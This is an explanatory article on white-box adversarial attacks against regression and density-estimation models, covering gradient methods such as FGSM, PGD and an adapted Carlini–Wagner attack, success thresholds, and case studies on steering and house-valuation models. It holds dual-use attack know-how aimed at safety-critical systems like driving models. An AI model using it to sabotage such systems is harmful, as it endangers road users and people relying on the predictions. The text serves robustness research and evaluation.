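# White-box adversarial attacks on regression and density-estimation models

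## Learned estimators and access to their gradients

In a white-box adversarial attack, someone who can read a model's internal parameters searches for a small change to the model's input that greatly changes its output. Most research on these attacks concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. Regression models instead output numbers, such as a price or a steering angle, and density-estimation models output probabilities, or whole probability distributions over quantities that nobody has measured directly. Both kinds of model are now often neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from fitting the network to data.

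### Regression and density estimation

Supervised learning trains a model on examples that come with the right answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides it into classification, where the answers are discrete, and regression, where they are continuous. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) uses data sets for regression tasks that include predicting the median house price in an area of Boston from 13 features, the position of a CT scan slice along the body from 384, and a program's malware risk score from 482.

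Training a regression model means choosing weights $w$ that make its predictions $f_w(x_i)$ close to the known answers $y_i$. The usual yardstick is the mean squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_w(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

With prices in thousands, if a house sold for 500 and the model predicted 480, the squared error is 400. Doubling the miss to 40 quadruples the squared error. A model that minimises this error learns to output the average answer for inputs like the one it has received. Its output is a single number, which doesn't show how widely the true answers vary around it.

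A density estimator learns that scatter. For a continuous quantity the probability of any exact value is zero, so the model works with a density: probability per unit of length, area or volume. An unconditional density estimator takes a data point $x$ and returns a score $p_w(x)$, high if the point resembles the training data and low if it does not. A conditional one takes an input and outputs a distribution over something else. Given a noisy brightness measurement, for example, it might output a bell curve for a star's distance, with its centre at 30 light years and a width of 5. *Fast likelihood-free cosmology with neural density estimators and active learning* (2019) fits such models to simulated data, so that a network learns how probable each observation is for given physical parameters. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) also covers the reverse direction,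 from an observation to the posterior, the distribution over the unknown parameters once the data are in. (In crowd counting, "density estimation" means something else: the regression of a map showing the number of people per unit of area.)

The standard score for a density estimator is the log-likelihood, $\log p_w(x)$, which is the logarithm of the density that the model assigns to a data point $x$. The log-likelihood of several independent points is the sum of their individual log-likelihoods. If a model assigns two points densities of 0.5 and 0.02, their log-likelihoods are about −0.69 and −3.91, and the total is about −4.61. A log-likelihood can be positive because a density can exceed 1.

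To compare two whole distributions, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

The divergence is the average amount by which the log-density under $p$ exceeds that under $q$, over points drawn from $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions match (almost everywhere), and it depends on the order of $p$ and $q$. For a fair coin, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and a biased one, with (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.51 if the draws come from the fair coin and 0.37 if they come from the biased one.

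The two quantities meet in training. Write $p^*$ for the unknown distribution that produced the data. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_w)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\big[\log p_w(x)\big]+\text{constant},$$

where the constant does not depend on the weights. Nobody can evaluate $p^*$, but samples from it are enough to estimate the average, so minimising the negative log-likelihood of the samples brings the model towards $p^*$. The cosmology estimators learn in this way. Squared error is in fact a special case: if the model's output is a bell curve of fixed width, its negative log-likelihood is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. An attacker can use KL divergence too, to measure how far an input change has moved the distribution that a model outputs.

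### Gradients, norms and budgets

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of several numbers changes while the others stay fixed. Computing gradients in a neural network takes little computation, because backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the network and computes the whole gradient in one pass. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input.

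The model $f_w(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with weights $w=(3,-1)$ outputs 1 for the input $x=(1,2)$. If the correct output is 2, the squared error is 1. The gradient of the error with respect to the weights is $(-2,-4)$, so a training step would raise both weights a little. The gradient with respect to the input is $(-6,2)$, so lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ increases the error, and a small change in $x_1$ affects it about three times as much as an equal change in $x_2$.

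When the output has several components, each has its own gradient, and the Jacobian stacks these gradients as the rows of a matrix. A lecture from WPI (2018), a university in Massachusetts, uses the function that turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(2x_1+x_2,\ \pi x_2,\ -x_1/x_2)$. At the point $(1,2)$ its Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & \pi\\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $J$ by a small input change predicts the change in the output. For the input change $(0,\,0.1)$, it predicts that the three outputs will change by 0.1, 0.314 and 0.025. The first two predictions are exact, but the third output changes by 0.024 because the function curves. The Jacobian describes the function locally, so its predictions become less reliable as the input change gets larger.

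How large a change is depends on the norm. For the perturbation $\delta=(0.3,-0.4)$:

| Norm | What it measures | Value for $(0.3,-0.4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| $L_2$ | Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.4 |

The budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest perturbation that the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. With $\varepsilon=0.45$, the perturbation above is within an $L_\infty$ budget but exceeds an $L_2$ budget, so a budget means little without its norm. It also means little without units. Nguyen and Raff, for example, allowed an $L_\infty$ change of 0.1 in features that they had first normalised with statistics from the training data.

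The choice of norm also affects the perturbation. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports that $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ limits on images lead to slight changes in all the pixels, which look like a faint blur if they are visible at all. An $L_1$ limit leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise. Attackers often also constrain each number to its valid range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel.

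Tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output because inputs have many dimensions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear model. If the input has $n$ numbers and the weights have average absolute size $m$, an attacker who moves each number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, while the perturbation's $L_\infty$ size stays at $\varepsilon$. For a 784-pixel image with weights of ±0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the output shifts by 7.84. Choosing the signs at random typically shifts it by about 0.28, because most of the changes cancel.

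### When the attack happens and what the attacker knows

*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) describes a surveyor who values houses with a regression model. Two houses are identical except that one is 1 km from a train station and the other is 4 km away. The model predicts £500,000 for the first and much less for the second. The second owner can gain by understating the distance, but the lie has to be limited to be plausible, since a claim to live next door to the station would be easy to catch. Changing the input while leaving the model unchanged is called evasion, or a test-time attack. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) states the usual formal version: the attacker replaces the input $X$ with any $X'$ in a ball of radius $r$ around it, and the true output $Y$ does not change. Poisoning is a separate subject,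 in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies it for regression.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). *UniAda* (2026), an attack on driving models that perform regression on images, assumes knowledge of the architecture, hyperparameters and weights. The architecture and weights are enough to compute an input gradient.

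A black-box attacker sees at most what the model returns for chosen inputs. The attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries, or train a substitute model, attack it with full access and hope that the perturbation also works on the original model. Other attacks use no gradients. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) attacks networks that replace slow simulations of heat and flow in nuclear systems. It uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations, recombines them and retains the better ones. Each candidate alters only a few inputs and stays within physical limits such as a sensor's calibration range.

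NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong and black-box attacks more practical. White-box tests are useful because they test a system against a worst-case opponent, and Biggio and Roli recount an example of why this matters. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a malicious-PDF detector built on a nonlinear classifier. Their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this robustness to the classifier's nonlinearity. But the strategy suited linear classifiers. When they later used an attack that followed the gradient of a nonlinear model, detectors of this kind proved vulnerable too.

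### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) introduced that gradient attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013 and posted online later. They came to the problem from computer security, where researchers had known since 2004 that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear filter. Their method moved a malicious input down the gradient of the classifier's score until the classifier labeled it harmless, while limiting the total change.

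In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described a similar method in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though their aim was to understand what image networks had learned rather than to model an attacker. For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a chosen wrong label $l$, they sought the perturbation $r$ with the smallest $L_2$ norm such that the classifier assigns $x+r$ to $l$ and every pixel stays in range. This is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser. According to Biggio and Roli, they had expected visible changes to the objects or the background. The changes were nearly invisible, yet a well-known network labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

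On handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made a small network misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in that network, and noise of 0.3 produced a 5% error rate. The direction of the perturbation causes the errors, and an attacker can use gradients to find it.

Running L-BFGS for every image is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the search to one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

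$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the classification loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign at that pixel. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the $L_\infty$ budget would raise it more. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on images of digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images. People can still read the perturbed digits easily. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

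A deep network's loss does curve, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the gradient afresh at each point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With $\alpha$ for the step size and $x^t$ for the input after $t$ steps,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

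$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside the allowed region around the original $x$ to the nearest point inside it. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each coordinate to within the budget of its original value. If the original is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, the budget is 0.1 and a step lands on $(0.63,\,0.45)$, the projection gives $(0.6,\,0.45)$. The method is called projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss, because this is equivalent to descent on the negative of the loss.

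Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the maximum within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers on two data sets, and it does not rule out a rare perturbation with much higher loss that gradient-based attacks miss.

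Interest in adversarial attacks on image classifiers grew quickly after 2013, and the weakness persists and is the subject of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Regression got little attention until about 2018. In December of that year, Nguyen and Raff noted "surprisingly little work" on it, much of it on special cases such as ensembles of linear models. The same month, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) also described regression as not yet widely explored, and showed that adversarial perturbations disrupt networks that colour black-and-white images or compress and reconstruct them. NIST's 2025 taxonomy still defines an adversarial example as an input whose classification the attacker can change, which does not cover attacks on models that output a price or a probability distribution.

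## What counts as a successful attack on a continuous output

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label. Almost any change to the input slightly changes a predicted price or steering angle, so an evaluator must first decide how far, and in which direction, the prediction has to move for an attack to count as successful.

### The classifier's margin

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. Balda and colleagues express the attacker's goal through the gap between the score of the original class $k$ and the best score among the others:

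$$M(x+\delta)=f_k(x+\delta)-\max_{l\neq k}f_l(x+\delta).$$

A classifier's label changes when the margin, which is the original class's score minus the highest other score, falls below zero. The overall size of the change in the scores doesn't determine whether this happens. Suppose three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first is the original class. A perturbation that turns the scores into 9, 2 and 0 changes them by 4.2 in Euclidean length, but the label stays the same and the margin grows from 2 to 7. A perturbation that turns them into 3.9, 4 and 1 changes them by only 1.5, but the label flips. An attacker who maximised the change in the scores could therefore increase the margin and leave the label unchanged.

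In regression the output is the answer, and no later step discards small differences. Nguyen and Raff note that the error is a continuous function of the output. If an attack moves a valuation from £500,000 to £540,000, the £40,000 change counts, and so would a change of £4,000. Regression therefore has no natural margin that separates a successful attack from a failed one. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) stated that adversarial attacks still had no formal definition in regression, and used the largest deviation within a budget instead.

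### Three objectives

That choice is the most common one. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker looks for the **largest error within the budget**:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ |f(x+\delta)-f(x)| .$$

*UniAda* defines regression attacks by how far the output moves from the original prediction. Balda and colleagues instead measure the squared distance from the true answer $y$, so an attack can succeed by one measure and fail by the other. Suppose a house is worth 500 and the model predicts 480. A perturbation that raises the prediction to 510 moves the output by 30 but halves the error. Attackers often don't know $y$, in which case Balda and colleagues substitute the original prediction $f(x)$, assuming the model is roughly right.

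An attacker can also fix the damage and economise on the perturbation. The objective is then the **smallest perturbation that shifts the output by at least $t$**:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)-f(x)\ge t .$$

Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, attacked models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from brain signals with this aim. Finally, an attacker may want a particular number $z$, and bring the **output as close as possible to the target**:

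$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \big(f(x+\delta)-z\big)^2 .$$

The linear model $f(x)=3x_1-x_2$ outputs 1 at the point $(1,2)$, and its gradient $(3,-1)$ has length 3.16. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the largest possible shift in the output is 1.58. Raising the output by $t=1$ takes a perturbation of length 0.32. If the target is 2 and the budget is 0.2, the attacker can raise the output only to 1.63. For a linear model, all three results can be computed from the gradient's length. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, so the best perturbation for one aim may be a poor one for another.

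Classifier research has two close counterparts, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give as common measures of robustness in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*: the average worst-case loss within a budget, and the average size of the smallest perturbation that produces an adversarial example. The first applies directly to regression, with squared error as the loss. The second requires a definition of an adversarial example. Any change of label counts for a classifier, but for a regression model someone has to choose $t$. Targeted attacks also differ, because an attacker who wants a valuation of £550,000 can overshoot, whereas one who wants the label "ostrich" loses nothing if the ostrich score goes far above the rest.

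### The Carlini–Wagner attack, adapted

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier output a chosen label $l$. Gradient methods handle a strict condition such as "the label must be $l$" badly, so the attack replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq l}Z_i(x')-Z_l(x'),\,-\lambda\Big).$$

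$Z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$. The penalty, again a margin, shrinks as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops shrinking once the target class leads by $\lambda$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the length of the perturbation.

Meng and colleagues kept this structure and replaced the margin with the remaining distance to the desired output:

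$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2+c\cdot\max\big(f(x)+t-f(x'),\,0\big).$$

If the model outputs 0.38 on the original input and $t$ is 0.2, the penalty term starts at 0.2, falls to 0.05 when the output reaches 0.53, and is zero from 0.58 upwards. Beyond that point the loss depends only on the length of the perturbation, so raising the output further does not reduce it.

Each input number must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack ensures this by a change of variables,

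$$x'=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(\omega)+1\big),$$

and optimises $\omega$ in place of $x'$. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of $\omega$ gives a valid input: 0 gives 0.5, and 2 gives 0.98. The optimiser can then move freely, with no need to clip anything.

The right $c$ varies from input to input. If it is too small, the optimiser incurs the penalty and leaves the output short of the goal, and if it is too large, the perturbation can be longer than necessary. Meng and colleagues ran a nine-round binary search, lowering $c$ after a success and raising it after a failure, and kept the shortest perturbation that worked.

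Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, left the Carlini–Wagner attack out of their experiments because, they wrote, it depends on decision boundaries and so cannot work on regression models. By then two groups had already adapted it. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, used a version without a threshold:

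$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2-c\,\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2 .$$

This objective rewards larger errors without limit. For a linear model, scaling up a perturbation increases its length linearly but the squared error quadratically, so beyond some point a larger perturbation always improves the objective, until the pixels reach the ends of their range. The constant $c$ therefore doesn't determine the size of the perturbation or the shift in the output, and both vary from image to image.

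### One driving task, attacked both ways

Chernikova and colleagues attacked the same task, predicting a car's steering angle from a camera image, as both classification and regression. They used 33,608 frames that the online school Udacity had released for a competition. Each frame came from a car's centre camera and was paired with the steering angle at that moment. They cropped the frames and shrank them to 128 × 128 pixels. The angles in the dataset are divided by 25 and range from −2.05 to 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.27. For classification, they split this range at −0.15 and 0.15 (3.75° either side of zero) into left, straight and right. About 70% of the frames were "straight".

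They trained two convolutional networks. Epoch had 25 million weights and classified 90% of frames correctly, while the other, based on an NVIDIA design, had 467 million weights and reached 86%. For regression they reported results only for Epoch, without the final layer that turns scores into class probabilities, and its mean squared error was 0.03. They assumed an attacker who knows the model completely and has taken over one of the car's control units. The attacker can replace the camera's image because the car's internal network doesn't check who sends a message.

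The attacks on the classifiers used the original Carlini–Wagner objective on 300 images, with one attempt per image for each of the two wrong directions. On the Epoch network, an $L_2$ perturbation of 0.82 was enough for all 600 attempts to succeed. A colour image of this size consists of 49,152 numbers between 0 and 1, so 0.82 is a root-mean-square change of about 0.004 per number, or one brightness step out of 255. The attack took about five seconds per image.

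The attack on the NVIDIA network needed a perturbation with a norm of 121. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that the network's complexity made it more robust, but if the pixels ran from 0 to 1, as their paper states, 121 is not a small perturbation. It is about 0.55 per number, and the largest possible distance between two such images is 222. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) treats a budget as small only if it is far below the norm of a typical data point, and a uniformly mid-grey image has a norm of 111. On that scale, the attack's success is little evidence about the effect of small perturbations.

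For the regression attack they took 100 images and set $c$ to 100, which they judged the best compromise between error and visibility. They then divided each image's squared error under attack by its squared error before:

| Percentile of the images | 10th | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in squared error | 1.19× | 1.38× | 2.43× | 6.31× | 20.88× |
| $L_2$ size of the perturbation | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

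(The two rows appear to rank the images separately, so a column need not describe a single image.) The largest growth was 69-fold, the figure given in the paper's abstract. This figure exaggerates the effect because a 69-fold increase in squared error is only an 8.3-fold increase in error, and because the ratio is largest where the model was almost exactly right before the attack. The largest squared error rose from 0.002 to 0.014, which corresponds to an increase in error from about 1.1° to about 3°.

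The paper's example image shows how the regression and classification versions of the task differ. The perturbation moved the predicted angle from −4.25° to −2.25°, or from −0.17 to −0.09 on the divided scale. This crossed the cut at −0.15, so the classification label would have changed from left to straight. A move from −20° to −18° is also a 2° shift, but it would not have changed the label.

Some of the absolute figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the attacked example a squared error of 0.05, which is above its own stated maximum of 0.014. The original prediction was off by 0.04 and the attack shifted it by 0.08, so the squared error can't have been more than 0.0144, and the 0.05 looks like a mistake. The unattacked model's average error of 0.03 is also far above the 0.002 maximum for the 100 attacked images before the attack. Perhaps those images were unusually easy.

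### How the threshold sets the success rate

Many papers use a success rate, as in classification, which requires a threshold. Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it moved the steering prediction by more than 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. They chose 0.3 partly because a deviation of that size visibly takes the car in a wrong direction. The threshold is demanding, since their three driving models had typical errors of about 0.1 and a model that always predicts "straight ahead" would have an error of 0.207.

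On one road image, a repeated version of FGSM moved the prediction from −0.042 to 0.031. This shift of 0.073 fails at a threshold of $t=0.3$ but would succeed at $t=0.05$. An optimisation-based attack moved the same prediction to 0.267, a shift of 0.309 that only just passes at $t=0.3$. The shift is close to the threshold because the attack's objective pulls the output towards $f(x)+0.3$ and doesn't reward going further. The attack's success rates of 91% to 99% on the three models therefore depend on scoring it at the threshold it was built to reach. At a threshold of 0.4, the same perturbations could look weak on the same models.

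*UniAda* reports several thresholds side by side. Its attack computes one perturbation for a whole driving video, here with a limit of 2 out of 255 on each pixel value. The comparison includes two earlier methods, DeepBillboard and Perturbation Attack. These are the shares of frames in which each moved the steering of a driving model called CILRS by more than the threshold:

| Attack | 3.5° | 14° | 21° | 28° |
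|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 96.3% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 45.4% |
| Perturbation Attack | 86.2% | 54.6% | 24.3% | 15.1% |
| DeepBillboard | 83.3% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 34.3% |
| FGSM | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

UniAda's attack looks nearly perfect if only the 3.5° results are reported, but at 28° it fails more often than it succeeds. The ranking of attacks also depends on the threshold. Perturbation Attack does slightly better than DeepBillboard at 3.5° and 14°, but at 28° DeepBillboard succeeds more than twice as often.

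Some attacks need a threshold. *DTP-Attack* (2026), a black-box attack on models that predict where road users will go, works from yes-or-no answers. Its criterion equals 1 if the chosen measure of damage exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, which divides all possible inputs into adversarial and non-adversarial regions. This gives the model a boundary like a classifier's, but the boundary is artificial and moves when the threshold changes.

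### Error against budget, beside random noise

Let $D_\varepsilon(x)$ be the largest shift that any perturbation within budget $\varepsilon$ can cause at input $x$. The success rate is the share of inputs for which $D_\varepsilon(x)\ge t$, so it depends on both $\varepsilon$ and $t$, and a single percentage fixes both. The average of $D_\varepsilon(x)$ needs no $t$. In fact it already combines all thresholds:

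$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_\varepsilon(x)\big]=\int_0^\infty \Pr\big(D_\varepsilon(x)\ge t\big)\,dt .$$

Plotting this average against $\varepsilon$ shows how quickly the change in output grows as the attacker is allowed larger perturbations. An actual attack gives only a lower bound on $D_\varepsilon(x)$, so the true curve may lie higher.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting such a curve for classifiers, with accuracy on the vertical axis. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured what is missed by comparing models at a single budget. Two models' curves can cross, so that one model is more robust against small perturbations and the other against large ones. When they varied the $L_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They propose comparing the areas under the curves instead of individual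 points. This argument does not depend on labels, and regression models' curves can cross too.

The success rate is meaningless if there is no limit on the perturbation. Chernikova and colleagues note that it reaches 100% if the attacker may change the image at will. In that case, the size of the perturbation is the informative measure.

The curve needs to be compared with the same plot for random noise of equal size. For a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights $w$, the best perturbation of $L_2$ length $\varepsilon$ shifts the output by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and a random one typically shifts it by about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt n$. If the input is a steering image of 49,152 numbers, the best perturbation therefore shifts the output about 222 times as far as a typical random one. If the two curves lie close together, knowing the gradient has hardly helped, because either the model is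 unstable in every direction or the budget is so large that any perturbation of that size would disturb it. Meng and colleagues made this comparison with $t=0.2$ and found that their attacks succeeded almost every time, while Gaussian noise of about the same length never did.

Testing with random noise can't replace the attack, however, because it can miss a rare failure that an attacker would deliberately search for. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test with a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

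### When only one direction counts

A seller who misdescribes a house to raise its valuation is worse off if the attack lowers it, but absolute error counts either change as a success. *UniAda* therefore multiplies each shift by +1 or −1 according to the intended direction, so that a shift the wrong way lowers the score. The signed score exposes failures that an absolute measure would hide. On real driving videos, an FGSM attack meant to make the MotionTransformer model speed up instead slowed the car by 0.41 km/h on average. DeepBillboard sometimes steered the same model left instead of right, possibly because the attack's updates use the absolute steering error.

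A signed measure can also hide a successful attack. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) first added up the steering angles over a whole drive. On a straight road, a successful attack made the sum rise and then drop sharply, ending close to the sum for an undisturbed drive even though the car had left its path. Summing the absolute differences from the undisturbed drive solved the problem. A signed measure still suits an attacker who wants to push the car in a particular direction, rather than just off its course.

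Benfield and colleagues, whose surveyor example appeared earlier, build the one-sided aim into model training. If the true value is $y$, the adversary's target is $z=y+\nu$ with $\nu>0$, and the adversary minimises the squared distance between the prediction and $z$. It is therefore penalised for overshooting $z$, unlike in the version by Meng and colleagues. That seems reasonable for a seller who wants £50,000 more without attracting attention.

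The surveyor chooses the weights $w$ of a linear model first, in the knowledge that sellers will react to them. This makes a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

$$\min_w\ \max_{X\in S(w)}\ F(w,X).$$

$S(w)$ is the set of the adversary's best responses to the weights $w$. $F$ is the sum of the mean squared errors on ordinary and manipulated data, both measured against the true values. The adversary often has many equally good responses, because many false descriptions lead to the same price. In a pessimistic formulation, the adversary is assumed to pick the one that hurts the surveyor most. This assumption makes little difference with a linear model, because at given weights every description that leads to the price $z$ causes the same error.

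Benfield and colleagues tested their bilevel model on 4,898 wines, each with 11 measured features and a quality score, and on 414 house sales with 6 features. The simulated adversaries were wine producers and house sellers who aimed for predictions two standard deviations above the true value. The model had lower test error than ordinary linear regression, but only under some settings. It did best when very few training examples could be manipulated (one for wine, two for houses). With many more, the advantage nearly disappeared, which they attributed to the model assuming too strong an adversary.

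They also found that the adversary changed distance to the nearest station more than any other feature in the housing data. They conclude that this feature is the most resilient, since fooling the model took a large change. It is at least as plausible that the feature is the least resilient. In a linear model, the most efficient perturbation changes the features with the largest weights most, so a feature that barely moves may just have little effect on the prediction.

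### Budgets that are not norms

Benfield and colleagues limit the adversary by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, rather than by a norm. The altered feature vector must have a similarity of at least, say, 0.95 with the true one. Because cosine similarity ignores length, an adversary can multiply every feature by 1.5 and keep a similarity of exactly 1. In a linear model without a constant term, this also multiplies the prediction by 1.5. The constraint is therefore looser than it looks, unless something else keeps the features in a plausible range.

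Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, drop the requirement that the input change be small. Their condition, which they call task-perceptual similarity, is that a person would give the same answer for both images. Fog can alter every pixel in a picture of a road, and a driver would still turn the wheel the same way. (Whether the right answer really stays the same is a question of its own.)

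Instead of adding a perturbation $\delta$, they train a neural network $\phi$ that turns a clear image into a foggy one. The aim is a minimum deviation $\theta$ in the steering model $N$, that is, $|N(\phi(x))-N(x)|\ge\theta$. The training loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{fog}}+\alpha\big(\theta-|N(\phi(x))-N(x)|\big).$$

$L_{\text{fog}}$ comes from CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. The collections here are clear driving scenes and about 3,700 photographs of fog in and around Zurich. The loss rewards realistic fog from which a second network can recover the original scene. The weight $\alpha$ replaces a budget and was set to 0.2, since image quality collapsed at 0.5.

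They set $\theta$ to 0.5 radians, or about 30°, and report that $\theta=0$ spoiled the images while $\theta=1$ took longer to train. The loss as printed can't explain these differences, because $\theta$ is only an added constant and has no effect on the gradient. A cut-off at zero, as in the adapted Carlini–Wagner penalty, would let $\theta$ affect the gradient. Without one, the differences must come from the code or from variation between runs.

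The resulting images differ from the originals by about 55 brightness levels out of 255 (root mean square), compared with at most 2 in the simulated videos for *UniAda*. Machiraju and Balasubramanian compared the adversarial fog with fog from the same generator trained without the steering term, which is a better comparison than random noise for such a change. Predictions on the two kinds of fog differed by an average of 1.09 radians (about 62°) for a steering model called AutoPilot and 0.76 radians for a second model. The steering term therefore had a large effect beyond that of the fog itself, although this comparison doesn't show which fog took the car further from its original course. Ten people also judged how realistic the pictures looked, but they weren't asked how they would steer. On average, nearly 48% found the adversarial fog real enough beside photographs of real fog.

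## How the perturbation is computed from the model's derivatives

For a linear model, an exact formula gives the largest shift in output that a perturbation within a given budget can cause. A neural network isn't linear, but it is often close to linear over a small region, so an attacker can find the best perturbation for a linear approximation of the network and, if necessary, repeat from the new point. Balda and colleagues derive their regression attacks this way.

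### One output and a linear model

Suppose $f(x)=3x_1+4x_2$ and an attacker wants to increase the output with a perturbation budget of 0.1. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $3\delta_1+4\delta_2$ at any input. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, each input can change by up to 0.1 independently, so the attacker raises both by 0.1. Under an $L_1$ budget, the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most 0.1, so the attacker raises only $x_2$, which has the larger weight. Under an $L_2$ budget, the best perturbation points in the direction of the weight vector $(3,4)$.

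| Budget norm | Best perturbation | Shift | Norm of the weights that determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | (0, 0.1) | 0.4 | $L_\infty$: 4 |
| $L_2$ | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 | $L_2$: 5 |
| $L_\infty$ | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | $L_1$: 7 |

The last column lists dual norms. The dual of a norm measures the weights by the largest shift that a perturbation of size 1 can cause:

$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w^\top\delta .$$

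The largest shift within the budget is therefore $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. As *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) notes, $L_2$ is its own dual, while $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ are duals of each other. In general the dual of $L_p$ is $L_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$, and this perturbation achieves the maximum:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(w)\odot|w|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{\,q-1}} ,$$

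where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For $L_\infty$, $q$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. For a nonlinear model the attacker puts a gradient in place of $w$. With the gradient of a classifier's training loss and an $L_\infty$ budget, the result is FGSM.

An attacker who knows the true answer $y$ can add the shift to whatever error the model already makes. A lemma in *Robust Linear Regression* gives the largest error as

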